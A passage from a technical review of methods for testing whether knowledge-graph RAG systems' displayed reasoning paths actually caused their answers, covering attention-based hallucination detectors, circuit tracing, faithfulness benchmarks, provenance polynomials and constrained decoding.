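Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, define a Path Reliance Degree (PRD) for this purpose. Let $S$ be the tokens of the triples on the shortest path from the question to the answer, and $\bar S$ the other tokens. For each head $h$ in each layer $l$, and each answer token $i$, take the weight on the path minus the weight on everything else. PRD is the average of these differences:

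$$\mathrm{PRD} = \underset{l,\,h,\,i}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\big[w_{lhi}(S)-w_{lhi}(\bar S)\big],$$

where $w_{lhi}(S)$ is the total weight that the head gives to the path when the model processes that token. A score of 1 means that all the attention goes to the path, and −1 means that none does.

Their second measure, the Semantic Alignment Score (SAS), compares the hidden state $\mathbf h_t$ of each of the answer's $n$ tokens with a vector $\mathbf g_i$ for each triple on or near the path. It takes the best match for each token and averages the results:

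$$\mathrm{SAS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\max_i \cos(\mathbf h_t,\mathbf g_i).$$

Li and colleagues computed both scores for 5,000 answers by Llama 2 to one-hop questions about films. Each prompt contained up to 20 triples. They expected wrong answers to have higher PRD, because a high score might mean that the model had relied on an obvious path and made little use of other facts. Wrong answers did have higher PRD on average, but only by 0.18 standard deviations. Their average SAS was lower by 0.60 standard deviations.

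Splitting the answers at the median of each score gives less clear results. The table shows the share of wrong answers in each group.

| | High SAS | Low SAS |
|---|---|---|
| High PRD | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Low PRD | 5.0% | 22.2% |

More attention to the path was associated with more errors when SAS was high, but with about half as many errors when SAS was low. PRD is therefore not a consistent warning sign. The choice of questions makes it even harder to interpret, because a one-hop question needs only one triple for each answer, and a good reader would concentrate on that triple.

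The scores are also surprisingly high. A head's weights add up to 1, so PRD equals twice the path's average share of the attention, minus 1. The median of 0.727 would mean that about 86% of all attention went to the path, which is often a small part of the prompt.

Li and colleagues used the scores to train a detector of wrong answers. They report its AUC, which is the same measure as AUROC.

| Information given to the detector | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
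|---|---|---|
| PRD only | 0.550 | 0.507 |
| SAS only | 0.632 | 0.633 |
| PRD and SAS | 0.657 | 0.673 |
| PRD, SAS and surface features of the answer | 0.833 | 0.851 |

PRD alone performed about as well as guessing. More than half of the full detector's advantage over guessing appeared only when Li and colleagues added the surface features, such as the answer's length and the number of commas and question marks. They don't report how well those features do alone. In their headline comparison, they label the full detector "PRD + SAS", which overstates how much the internal measures contribute.

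Neither score can validate a displayed path. Li and colleagues find the path by starting from the correct answer, which nobody has when a system answers a new question. An auditor could compute the scores for the displayed path instead, but Li and colleagues didn't test that. SAS also has the same weakness as the similarity measure used to evaluate XGRAG. Even if the model recalls "Lebanese" from memory, its hidden state for that word may closely resemble the triple that contains it.

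### Attention to every node and edge

*Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents LUCID, a detector that uses attention in more detail and doesn't need to know the correct path. LUCID records how much attention each head in each layer gives to every node and edge in the retrieved subgraph, and measures how closely each relation resembles the question. A graph neural network combines this information to predict whether the response contains a false or unsupported statement.

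In one example of the kind of error they want to catch, the question asks for a business conference sponsored by a company called PLS Inc. The triples identify MarketMakers as the business conference, but the model chose another event, Dealmakers Expo, and explained that its name sounded business-focused.

Two people annotated responses from three graph systems, including Think-on-Graph, and a third settled disagreements. On average, 29.65% of the responses contained a hallucination. Zhu and colleagues trained LUCID on responses from one system and tested it on all three, using three question sets. Its AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.81 across the nine combinations of system and question set, and it beat all 15 rival methods in six of them, though some of the margins were tiny.

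Attention weights contributed most to this detector's performance. Replacing them with random numbers made the detector much worse, while leaving out the similarity between relations and the question hurt it less. Zhu and colleagues also tried averaged hidden-state scores in place of attention, and these did little better than random numbers. This result doesn't contradict the success of Brink and colleagues, who trained their probe on full hidden states and used it to answer a different question.

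LUCID seems to be a useful warning system. Zhu and colleagues used it to send suspicious answers from a small model to a larger one, which gave nearly the larger model's accuracy at less than half the cost. But its labels concern whether an answer is true and supported. If a model ignored the path and remembered that Alaouié is Lebanese, LUCID should correctly classify the answer as free of hallucination.

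### Does attention explain an answer?

Researchers have argued about this since well before GraphRAG. Cheng and colleagues cite two 2019 papers whose titles sum up the disagreement, *Attention is not Explanation* and *Attention is not not Explanation*.

The case for using attention weights as evidence is that attention is the only way for information to move from the path's tokens to the position where the model writes its answer. If no head gave any weight to a triple at any stage, that triple couldn't have affected the answer. The weights also come from the original run, so reading them doesn't cause the model to switch to a backup source.

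However, a large attention weight doesn't show what information the head took or what the model did with it. A head can attend strongly to a token and pass on very little, and later layers can discard what it does pass on. Information also travels indirectly. One layer might copy the nationality from the triple to the end of the prompt, where a later layer might read it. The final step would then show attention to a punctuation mark or an instruction instead of the triple. If different attention patterns can lead to the same answer, no single pattern fully explains it.

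*Jevidence* shows that raw attention weights can reveal little. For one classifier, ranking parts of a document by the attention they received from the last token put human-marked evidence first for 15.6% of questions, compared with 9.9% for random ranking. The same method reached 64.9% on another classifier. Jevidence, which learns how to weigh each attention head, reached about 90% on both. Nearly half of the total weight it learned was negative, meaning that attention from some heads counted against a passage.

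Attention contains useful information, but extracting it usually requires a trained method, which learns whatever its training labels describe. LUCID learned to recognize hallucinations, and Jevidence learned to predict the effects of deletions. Cheng and colleagues judged Jevidence by how well it found relevant evidence. If an interface highlighted the triples with the most attention without using such a method, users might well take the highlighting as proof that those triples produced the answer.

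### Tracing circuits through the model

Circuit tracing follows information through the whole network, not only through attention. It produces an attribution graph, which is unrelated to a knowledge graph. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), each node represents a token at some stage of the computation, and each edge shows how much one token's representation contributed to another's in producing a chosen output token.

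An ordinary language model is too complicated to divide up exactly like this, so the method uses a simplified copy:

1. It replaces some of the model's components with substitutes called transcoders, which break the activity into a small number of active units.
2. It fixes the attention weights at the values they had in the original run.
3. The simplified computation is now linear, so the output can be written as a sum of contributions.
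4. It adds up the contributions between each pair of tokens.

Because of the second step, the graph shows how information flowed given where the model attended, but not why the model attended there. In the earlier example of the 1946 World Series, the system retrieved two identical chains ending at different stadiums. If the attention heads determined the choice between them, the graph would not explain that choice.

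Guo and colleagues used graphs to trace how Llama-3 8B answered multi-hop questions with retrieved text. For each of three benchmarks, they compared the graphs for 500 correct answers with those for 500 incorrect ones, as judged by another language model. The graphs for correct answers had longer chains and more connections, and were less fragmented. Importance was spread over more tokens, and more of the activity took place in the model's middle layers.

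In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues mixed helpful and distracting passages for 667 questions. When the answer was correct, more of the contributions ran between the words of the question, especially in the early layers. When it was wrong, more ran from the question to parts of the answer that matched the retrieved text. They take this to mean that the model had relied on text that only looked relevant.

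They also tried to change this behaviour by increasing attention within the question, reducing early attention to the retrieved text, and later increasing attention between the question and the answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%. This is better evidence than a correlation because they intervened in the computation. However, they report results only for all three changes together and don't compare them with an arbitrary change of similar size, so it isn't clear which change helped or whether accuracy rose for the reason they give.

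Guo and colleagues label incorrect answers "unfaithful" and train a detector on those labels. The detector was about 11.5% more accurate on average than the model's own judgment of its answers. But a correct answer isn't evidence that its displayed path is causally faithful, because the model could have recalled the answer through a long, well-connected chain of internal steps in which the path played no part. Question difficulty could also explain some of the pattern, if easier questions tend to produce both correct answers and graphs of a certain shape.

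Their results show why a display can accurately explain a wrong answer. Wrong answers relied *more* on retrieved text than right ones did, so displaying that text might better explain what caused a wrong answer than a right one. The "Syrian" display is an example, since it would accurately explain an answer that a detector trained on correctness should flag.

Circuit tracing could still help test a path if researchers asked a narrower question. For the answer "Lebanese", they could measure how much the two displayed triples, the birthplace triple, and the components that store facts each contributed. They could then block the contribution from the displayed triples while holding the fact-storing components at their original activity. This experiment is required by Halpern's definition, and an auditor can't carry it out by editing the prompt.

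## What accuracy and faithfulness benchmarks measure

Most developers report benchmark scores, often including one called "faithfulness", instead of running experiments like these on their systems. A displayed path could mean that the system retrieved these facts, that the facts support the answer, or that they produced it. The usual scores don't test whether the facts produced the answer.

| Score | What it compares | Claim it tests |
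|---|---|---|
| Hits@1 | The system's top answer with the correct answers | None, only whether the answer is right |
| F1 | All the system's answers with all the correct answers | None, only whether the answers are right and complete |
| Context precision, retrieval recall | The retrieved items with those the benchmark lists as relevant | The system retrieved these (relevant) facts |
| Support-based faithfulness | The claims in the answer with the retrieved material | These facts support the answer |
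| Citation precision and recall | The cited items with those the benchmark lists as relevant | These facts support the answer, if the benchmark's list is good |

Citation precision is the share of cited items that are on the benchmark's list, and citation recall is the share of listed items that the answer cites.

If a model answers "Lebanese" from memory and the interface displays the two triples about *Kafr Kasem*, the system gets full marks for accuracy, faithfulness and citations. The answer is right, the triples support it, and a benchmark would list the same ones. The display that correctly traces the wrong answer "Syrian" to the film's country of production would get zero for accuracy and citations.

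### A high faithfulness score for empty answers

*Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (Capozzi and Helbing, 2026) introduces an agent that answers questions about Swiss companies from a graph of over five million nodes, and compares it with six other systems on 300 questions. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 1 for support-based faithfulness, relevance to the question, and how much of the reference answer it contained. The table shows three of the systems.

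| System | Faithfulness | Relevance | Share of reference answer | Runs flagged as unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search of the text | 0.975 | 0.047 | 0.030 | 94.0% |
| Vector search of the text | 0.905 | 0.081 | 0.066 | 0% |
| Agent with the graph | 0.898 | 0.689 | 0.574 | 7.3% |

Keyword search had the highest faithfulness score of all seven systems and almost never answered the question. Capozzi and Helbing explain that an empty or generic answer contains few unsupported claims. Keyword search's 94% failure rate is based on signs of failure in the logs, such as errors and empty answers, rather than on answers that GPT-5 judged wrong. These signs differ between systems, and the 0% rate for vector search means only that it always returned some text. On a second set of 60 questions with hand-checked answers, Capozzi and Helbing measured correctness instead of faithfulness.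 Keyword search scored 0.237 and the agent 0.828.

For 80% of those 60 questions, the agent both retrieved material that overlapped with the reference answer and gave a substantially correct answer. A model could do both while answering from memory. That is unlikely here, because few people write about the registered addresses of small Swiss companies, and the same language model scored only 0.143 for correctness with vector search. The graph probably produced most of the agent's right answers, but the evidence for this is the obscurity of the questions, not the 80% figure.

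### Retrieved items and cited items

A citation score also depends on which items the evaluator treats as the system's evidence. Akarsu, Büyükçolak and colleagues tested this in *A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability* (2026), using 296 questions about a synthetic set of aerospace requirements and 200 multi-hop questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Their GraphRAG system finds eight items that resemble the question, follows links for up to two hops, and gives the model at most 15 items.

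| GraphRAG system | Aerospace requirements | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Items in the prompt | 14.9 | 11.2 |
| Share of these that were relevant | 12–13% | 23% |
| Items cited in the answer | 4.9–5.0 | 3.4 |
| Share of these that were relevant | 48–49% | 65% |

GraphRAG has the lowest precision in every setting when an evaluator counts everything in the prompt as evidence. It ranks first or ties for first overall when the evaluator counts only what the answer cites, though agents do better on requirements questions with three or more hops. Akarsu and colleagues think this difference in what evaluators count explains part of the disagreement over whether GraphRAG beats ordinary retrieval.

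Neither way of counting identifies the items that influenced the answer. The model received about ten items that it didn't cite, and any of them could have affected what it wrote. One control experiment added links between irrelevant Wikipedia paragraphs, which lowered the relevant share of the prompt from 23% to 14%. The F1 score for citations fell by 0.02 to 0.09, depending on the number of hops. The extra paragraphs evidently had some effect, but perhaps only because they took up space that relevant ones would have filled.

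Faithfulness scores also depend on which model judges the answers. On the same Wikipedia answers, GPT-4.1 rated 88% as faithful and GPT-5.4 rated 47%. Akarsu and colleagues also had each model judge the same 300 inputs again after eleven weeks. GPT-5.4 changed 44% of its verdicts, compared with 12% when it repeated the task on the same day. GPT-4.1's new verdicts matched its old ones about half the time, which is no better than chance. A small difference between two published faithfulness scores may therefore be due to which model judged the answers or when it did so.

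When a claim is numerical, fixed rules can check its support more strictly and reliably than a language model can. In *OntoKG-EQ* (2026), Nasir, Saeed and colleagues test whether the evidence delivered with a finding is enough by itself to satisfy the condition behind it. The evidence for 2 of 21 financial findings lacked necessary volume data, and a repair fixed both. However, a path would pass this test even if the model that wrote the answer had ignored the path.

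### Giving credit for using the graph

Two newer scores are meant to distinguish between answers from a graph and answers from a model's memory. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) introduced them in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, along with a system called CCoR.

One of their questions asks which team with the fight song "Bow Down to Washington" Nate Robinson played for. CCoR first follows a chain of relations from Robinson to eight candidate teams, then follows a second chain to check their fight songs, which leaves only Washington Huskies football. If the second chain fails, a language model chooses among the candidates using its own knowledge. If the first chain fails, the model answers the whole question from memory.

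Each answer $i$ gets a weight $w_i$. The weight is 1 if a graph query produced the final answer, 0.5 if the graph supplied only partial results, such as the eight candidates, and 0 if the model answered without the graph. The Knowledge-Grounded Rate (KGR) is the average weight over $N$ questions, and Faithful-F1 multiplies it by the average F1 score:

$$\mathrm{KGR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i, \qquad \text{Faithful-F1} = \mathrm{KGR} \times \mathrm{F1}.$$

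Suppose a system answers ten questions, six with a graph query, two from partial results and two from memory. Its KGR is (6 + 1 + 0)/10 = 0.7. If its F1 is 0.8, its Faithful-F1 is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

These scores do measure something that accuracy does not. Without a graph, GPT-4.1-mini had an F1 of 47.7% on WebQSP, but a KGR and Faithful-F1 of zero. CCoR had an F1 of 78.0%, a KGR of 90.4% and a Faithful-F1 of 70.5%.

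However, multiplying two averages hides whether the correct answers came from the graph. Suppose two systems each answer five questions from the graph and five from memory. System A gets only the graph questions right, and System B gets only the memory questions right. Both have a KGR of 0.5, an F1 of 0.5 and a Faithful-F1 of 0.25, even though none of System B's correct answers came from the graph. Multiplying each question's weight by its F1 score before averaging would give 0.5 for System A and 0 for System B.

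The weights record which part of the program ran. This is good evidence of influence for CCoR's fully weighted answers, because they come directly from a database query, but much weaker evidence when a language model reads the query results and then writes the answer. By Liu and colleagues' definition, an answer should get a weight of at most 0.5 if the model adds its own knowledge to the graph's results. Yet they report a KGR of 56.5% for Think-on-Graph on WebQSP, which is possible only if at least 13% of its answers got full weight. A language model writes every Think-on-Graph answer and is instructed to use its own knowledge, so some of the fully weighted answers may have come from the model's memory.

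### Checking each stage

A single score can't locate a failure. TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer (2026), in *TRIAGE*, propose a series of checks instead, most of which need no list of correct answers. Let $M_q$ be the names in the question, $V_q$ the graph nodes that match them, and $V_S$ all the nodes in the retrieved subgraph. $M_a$ and $V_a$ are the names and matching nodes for the answer. The checks are:

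1. **Query Grounding Rate**, $|V_q|/|M_q|$: how many of the question's names are in the graph.
2. **Entity Retrieval Coverage**, $|V_q \cap V_S|/|M_q|$: how many of them the system retrieved.
3. **Reasoning Readiness Score**: how many pairs of these names a path connects within the retrieved subgraph. If the question has only one name, the score is 1 if the system retrieved it.
4. **Answer Reasoning Faithfulness**: of the retrieved triples whose subject and object both appear in the answer, how many have a relation label that appears there too.
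5. **Answer Grounding Rate**, $|V_a \cap V_S|/|M_a|$: how many of the answer's names the system retrieved.

The first low score shows where to look for the problem. In one example, a user asks whether the director of *Inception* also directed *Interstellar*. The graph has separate nodes for "Christopher Nolan" and "Chris Nolan", so the system retrieves both films but finds no path between them. The first two scores are 1 and the third is 0, which correctly leads a developer to the duplicate node.

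The checks are less informative for the question about *Kafr Kasem*. The question contains only one name, so the first three scores are all 1 once the system retrieves a matching node, even if it retrieves nothing about the director's nationality. The answer "Lebanese" gets a perfect Answer Grounding Rate if the subgraph contains a node for "Lebanese". If the model writes "Borhane Alaouié is Lebanese", its Answer Reasoning Faithfulness is 0 because the sentence doesn't contain the word "nationality". TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues acknowledge that this check can miss paraphrases. All these scores would be the same if the model had answered from memory. The first three can't measure influence on the answer, since the software can compute them before the model writes anything.

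A small experiment shows why it is still worth checking retrieval separately. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues wrote 96 questions about how entities in a graph are related and ran each through five retrieval methods. In 70 of the 480 runs, the system retrieved fewer than half of the names in the question. The subgraph contained all the entities in the correct answer in only 44% of those 70 runs, but the model answered correctly in 77%. So in at least 23 runs the model answered correctly without all the expected evidence, perhaps from memory or by guessing, and Hits@1 counts those runs as successes.

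TRIAGE also includes KG Net Impact, a measure from an earlier benchmark that compares runs with and without the graph. It is the answer's grounding score with the retrieved triples minus its score without them. This tests the graph's influence, but only on the grounding score and as an average over many questions. Like the deletion test, it can miss the graph's contribution to an overdetermined answer. The 96-question experiment didn't test this measure.

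### Questions the model has already learned

Accuracy would be better evidence of the graph's influence if the model couldn't answer the questions without it. Many popular benchmarks don't meet this condition. For example, GPT-5.5 scored 79% on WebQSP without a graph. In *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* (2026), Lin, Liu and colleagues show how much training dates matter. They gave three Qwen models questions about films and sport from March 2024, without retrieval.

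| Model | Training data ends | Films | Sport | Films, fast-changing facts | Sport, fast-changing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | June 2023 | 24.4% | 16.2% | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | October 2023 | 34.3% | 23.8% | 15.6% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | mid-2024 | 43.9% | 32.7% | 22.3% | 27.4% |

Lin and colleagues point out that the models' rating on a general leaderboard rose by only 6.7%. That comparison is weak because a percentage change in such a rating has no clear meaning, and the newer models may have been better in other ways. The results for fast-changing facts are more persuasive, since a model couldn't learn about a recent film through better reasoning alone.

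HybridRAG-Bench builds new questions from scientific papers published after the tested models' training cutoffs. Software extracts a knowledge graph from the papers and picks paths through it. A language model then writes a question and answer from each path and the related text. The first three sets contain 2,869 questions on artificial intelligence, governance and bioinformatics.

DeepSeek V3.2, the largest model tested, answered 38% to 44% of the questions correctly without retrieval. The best graph system, EvoReasoner, raised this to between 69% and 76%, though it may have benefited from coming from the same earlier work as the software that built the graphs. Other designs gained much less. With the same model, Think-on-Graph scored between 39% and 44%, and Reasoning on Graphs between 35% and 41%. A system can therefore retrieve and display paths while adding almost nothing to the model's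 accuracy.

A model can still answer some of the new questions from memory or by guessing. Asked to reason step by step but given no papers, Qwen2.5-72B correctly answered 25% to 32% of the simplest, single-hop questions. A new paper can repeat old facts, and some answers are easy to guess. The model also correctly answered 83% to 92% of the counterfactual questions, which ask how a result would change if, for example, the researchers had used another method. Those questions made up 18% of the governance set but about 42% of the model's correct answers on it. The ordinary multi-hop questions are more useful for testing a path, because the same model answered only 18% to 26% of them correctly without retrieval, compared with 55% to 66% using EvoReasoner.

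Newer models may also have trained on these papers, but developers can use the software to make new questions from later papers. Even with a new benchmark, the gain from retrieval would be an average across questions, so it wouldn't show which retrieved triples produced a particular answer.

### Repeated answers from the same subgraph

Evaluators sometimes ask a system the same question several times and treat agreement among the answers as a sign of reliability. Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, shows that this can fail when the system retrieves nearly the same evidence every time. Repeating the question then measures how much the model's answers vary given that evidence, but not the quality of the evidence.

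In one example, the question is which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The correct answer is Seti I, but the retriever starts from Ramesses II and finds a coherent set of facts about him. The system answers "Ramesses II" all five times. Julka calls this retrieval-state lock-in. Lock-in can also happen when retrieval returns nothing each time and the model keeps giving the same answer from memory.

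Across six sets of questions, all five answers agreed in 42% of the graph system's errors. The figure was 59% for ordinary vector retrieval, so the problem isn't specific to graphs. These figures are upper limits on lock-in, because a model can also repeat a wrong answer when its evidence is adequate.

Checking the graph path can also miss the error. Julka's path-support score measures whether the entities in the answer are reachable from those in the question. "Ramesses II" receives a high score because the wrong answer is connected to the wrong starting point. In this case, only a comparison with the retrieved passages raised a warning, because they contradicted the answer.

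Julka therefore combined the checks and accepted an answer only if repeated answers agreed, the passages supported it and the graph connected it to the question. This rule accepted fewer than 8% of all answers. About 92% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 70% of all answers. The rule also can't show whether an answer came from the path or from the model's memory. Julka notes that passages can support an answer even if the model didn't follow the retrieved path, and leaves testing whether it did to future work.

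## Systems built so that the trace is part of the computation

A developer can build a system so that its trace takes part in producing the output, instead of testing afterwards whether a path mattered. Researchers have tried letting a database compute the answer, preventing the model from writing any path that the graph doesn't contain, and replacing the graph encoder with one whose output is a sum over nodes. Each method guarantees something that an ordinary GraphRAG display can't, but only for one step, and the model's memory can still affect the other steps.

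### Letting the database answer

GraphRAGProv, the system behind the *Kafr Kasem* example, works as follows:

1. A language model reads the source passages and writes triples. For each triple it also supplies quotations that support the subject, the relation and the object.
2. Ordinary software finds the exact position of each quotation in the passage. If it can't find one, it asks the model for a correction.
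3. When a user asks a question, the model translates it into SPARQL, a query language for graphs.
4. The database runs the query, and whatever it returns is the answer. If it returns nothing, the system has no other way to answer.
5. A tool called NPCS rewrites the query so that the database also returns a record of the triples it combined.

In the running example, the query returns every *n* for which the graph contains both (Kafr Kasem, director, *d*) and (*d*, nationality, *n*) for some *d*. The result is "Lebanese".

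The record in step 5 is a provenance polynomial, which Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen developed in *Provenance Semirings* (2007). Each stored triple has its own variable. Multiplying variables means the query used those triples together, and adding terms means there were alternative ways to reach the answer. If $x_1$ is the director triple and $x_2$ is the nationality triple, the polynomial for "Lebanese" is $x_1 x_2$.

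Now suppose that a second passage also gives Alaouié's nationality. GraphRAGProv stores this as a separate copy of the triple, $x_3$, with its own link to the text. The answer then has two derivations:

$$P = x_1 x_2 + x_1 x_3 = x_1 (x_2 + x_3).$$

You can find out what a deletion would do by setting the deleted triples to 0 and the others to 1, and reading multiplication as "and" and addition as "or".

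| Deleted triples | Value of $P$ | Result of the query |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and (1 or 1) = 1 | Lebanese |
| Director, $x_1$ | 0 and (1 or 1) = 0 | Nothing |
| One copy of the nationality, $x_2$ | 1 and (0 or 1) = 1 | Lebanese |
| Both copies, $x_2$ and $x_3$ | 1 and (0 or 0) = 0 | Nothing |

The polynomial lists every way the query could reach the answer, so an auditor doesn't have to guess at backup sources, as they would with a language model. The auditor can also use arithmetic to check the effect of any combination of deletions, without running the system again.

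Database researchers have also defined a degree of causation for such cases. In *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (2010), a fact is an actual cause of an answer if there is a set of other facts, $\Gamma$, such that the answer survives the removal of $\Gamma$ but disappears when the fact goes too. *From Database Repairs to Causality in Databases and Beyond* (2023) works through an example in which the fact's responsibility is

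$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + |\Gamma|},$$

using the smallest set that works. The director triple has a responsibility of 1 because nothing else has to go first. Each copy of the nationality has a responsibility of ½, because the other copy has to go first. A simple deletion test would score both copies at zero.

GraphRAGProv guarantees that the database derived the answer from the triples in its trace, combined as the trace shows. The trace is causally faithful by construction for this database step, because the model's memory can't change the result once the query has run.

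The algebra doesn't cover every question, though. Counting Alaouié's films requires aggregating triples, which basic polynomials don't capture. *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) describes an extension for counts, sums, maxima and minima. Finding which of his films he did not write may require subtracting one set from another. According to *Data Flow Control* (2026), there is no generally accepted polynomial for set subtraction or for recursive queries.

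### Exact records of bad queries

El Amrani and Galárraga tested GraphRAGProv on 200 questions from each of two multi-hop benchmarks, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. A complete trace had to lead from the answer through every triple to matching words in the source.

| Stage reached | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| The query ran | 200 | 198 | 398 |
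| The query returned an answer | 193 | 134 | 327 |
| The system produced a complete trace | 193 | 118 | 311 |

These figures measure how often a trace was available, not how often the answer was right. The conditions were much easier than in real use. The researchers built each graph only from the passages that the benchmark lists as evidence, and gave the model the question, the expected answer and the reasoning evidence while it extracted triples and wrote queries. El Amrani and Galárraga acknowledge that the results don't establish how well the system would do on unseen questions.

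Giving the model the answer also limits what the traces can prove, because a model that knows the answer can extract a triple or write a query that leads to it. In an ordinary run, the model wouldn't have the benchmark's answer, but it might recall one from its own memory. Post-rationalization would then still be possible while the model extracts triples or writes the query, and the database would accurately record the resulting derivation.

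In one published case, the question asks which country the director of the film *Meesaya Murukku* is from. The system correctly answered "India", and its trace led to the word "Indian" in the source. But in that sentence, "Indian" describes the film rather than the director. The database used the triple exactly as recorded in the polynomial, so the error is in the extraction. A reader who follows the link to the sentence can catch the error, which is a good argument for storing exact quotations.

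The other question was when the publisher of the game *Labyrinth* ceased operating. The query returned the right year, 1986, from two triples that the sources support, but it didn't establish that Acornsoft had published the game. Checking each triple against its source wouldn't reveal that this link is missing. A user would have to notice the gap in the derivation, probably by reading the query, and few users can read SPARQL. The model presumably got the connection to Acornsoft from the reasoning evidence it was given. In ordinary use, it could get such a connection from memory.

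Errors of this kind may be common when a model has no help. The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses ChatKBQA, an earlier query-writing system. In an analysis of ChatKBQA's mistakes on WebQSP, the largest group came from the logical structure of the query.

If the query returns nothing, there is no polynomial to inspect. In one case, the question was when Aldobrandino's father was born. The graph contained both the father and his birth date, but under two identifiers for the same person, so the query couldn't join them. The researchers found this by examining the graph directly. Liu and colleagues warn that an empty result can mean that the query was wrong or the graph was incomplete, or it can be the correct answer. If a system reported "no such person" whenever a query returned nothing, its trace wouldn't support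 that conclusion.

The traces can also reveal faults in a benchmark. For a question about the Caledon River, the system derived its answer from one passage that supports both necessary relations, although the benchmark lists two. A citation score would count the unused passage as missing.

### Stopping the model from inventing triples

Constrained decoding lets the language model choose the path but limits what it can write. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced one version in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*. The software collects every path of up to two hops from the entities in the question and stores the paths as text in a trie, a tree in which texts with the same beginning share a branch. A small fine-tuned model then writes a path, choosing each token from those the trie allows next.

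Let $p(w)$ be the model's probability for the next token $w$, and let $C(w)$ be 1 if some stored path continues with $w$ and 0 if none does. As *Constrained Decoding* (2026) describes the general method, the software removes the invalid tokens and rescales the rest:

$$p'(w) = \frac{p(w)\,C(w)}{\sum_v p(v)\,C(v)}.$$

Suppose the model has written "Kafr Kasem, director, Borhane Alaouié". For simplicity, treat each relation as one token. The model gives "nationality" a probability of 0.30 and "place of birth" 0.10, and the remaining 0.60 goes to tokens that don't continue any path in the graph. The constraint removes those tokens and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, so "nationality" is still three times as likely as "place of birth". If the model selects "nationality", the only entity it can write next is "Lebanese".

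The constraint therefore guarantees that every completed path exists in the graph, but it doesn't control why the model chooses one valid path over another. For the question about the 1946 World Series, the graph contained two chains that differed only in the stadium at the end. Both would be in the trie, and a model that had learned "Busch Stadium" in training could complete the chain that ends there. That path would exist in the graph and support the answer, even though the model had chosen it to fit an answer it already had.

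Training may encourage this. Luo and colleagues trained the model on the shortest paths from the question's entities to the known answer, as in Reasoning on Graphs, so it learned to write paths that end at the correct answer. Dell'Oro's results with meaningless names also suggest that an entity's name influences the choice.

After each path, the software lifts the constraint and the model writes a provisional answer. A larger, general-purpose model then reads ten paths with their provisional answers and writes the final answer, also unconstrained. Without the larger model, the F1 score fell from 73.2% to 57.0% on WebQSP and from 60.9% to 39.4% on ComplexWebQuestions, so the system depends heavily on a model that can use its memory. *Reason-Align-Respond* (2025) describes a later system with a similar structure, in which a language model called the "Consolidator" derives the final answers.

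Luo and colleagues report a "faithful reasoning ratio" of 100%. This is the share of correct answers whose path exists in the graph, so it measures neither support nor causal faithfulness. The same experiment contains better evidence about the path's role. When they removed the constraint on ComplexWebQuestions, the ratio fell to 48.1% but accuracy hardly changed. The system was evidently able to reach many right answers without a valid path. (On WebQSP, accuracy did fall, so the constraint can also help a model find the answer.)

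One of their examples concerns the birthplace of the American football player JaMarcus Russell. Without the constraint, the model wrote a path that ended in Tampa, then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama". Since the path led to another city, the answer almost certainly came from memory. With the constraint, the path ended in Mobile, which was also the answer. The constrained output is better because it contains no false statement. But the mismatch was a useful warning that the model was ignoring its path, and if a constrained model still answered from memory, there would be no mismatch to reveal it.

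### Writing a chain inside the answer

In *Decoding on Graphs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the same model writes both the path and the answer. The prompt contains the question's graph as text, with up to 120 triples for the two Freebase benchmarks. The model writes a "well-formed chain", in which every triple exists in the graph and includes an entity from the question or from an earlier triple. In the running example, it could start only with triples about *Kafr Kasem*, but after writing the director triple it could also use those about Alaouié. The software enforces this by setting the score of every invalid token to minus infinity. The model can comment freely between triples, and it also writes its final answer freely.

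The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B under three conditions, all with the graph in the prompt.

| Benchmark | No chain | Chain without the constraint | Chain with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 87.6% | 89.9% | 91.1% |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 67.1% | 72.1% | 75.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 54.6% | 80.9% | 84.0% |

On WebQSP, the model was nearly as accurate without writing a chain, so it didn't need one for most of those questions. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, where every question is multi-hop, writing a chain added 26 points and the constraint added another 3. This agrees with the experiments on written reasoning, where models relied more on their written steps when they had no easier way to reach the answer.

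A well-formed chain can still be the wrong one. With the constraint, none of Llama's triples on 2WikiMultiHopQA broke the rules for a well-formed chain, compared with 13% to 17% without it. But the constrained chains matched the benchmark's reference chains with an F1 score of only about 80%. Some of the differences may be legitimate alternative routes, and others are probably triples that are true but irrelevant.

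Li and colleagues also noticed that models relied on their own knowledge when the graph contained no plausible answer. They reasonably excluded those questions because they wanted to study reasoning on graphs. A deployed system can't exclude them, so it could show a user a chain of valid triples next to an answer the model drew from its own knowledge, even when the constraint works as designed.

### Earlier attempts in recommender systems

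Recommender-system researchers had already tried to build faithful paths. Their graphs link users to products, and a path might explain a film recommendation by pointing to an actress who also appeared in a film the user watched.

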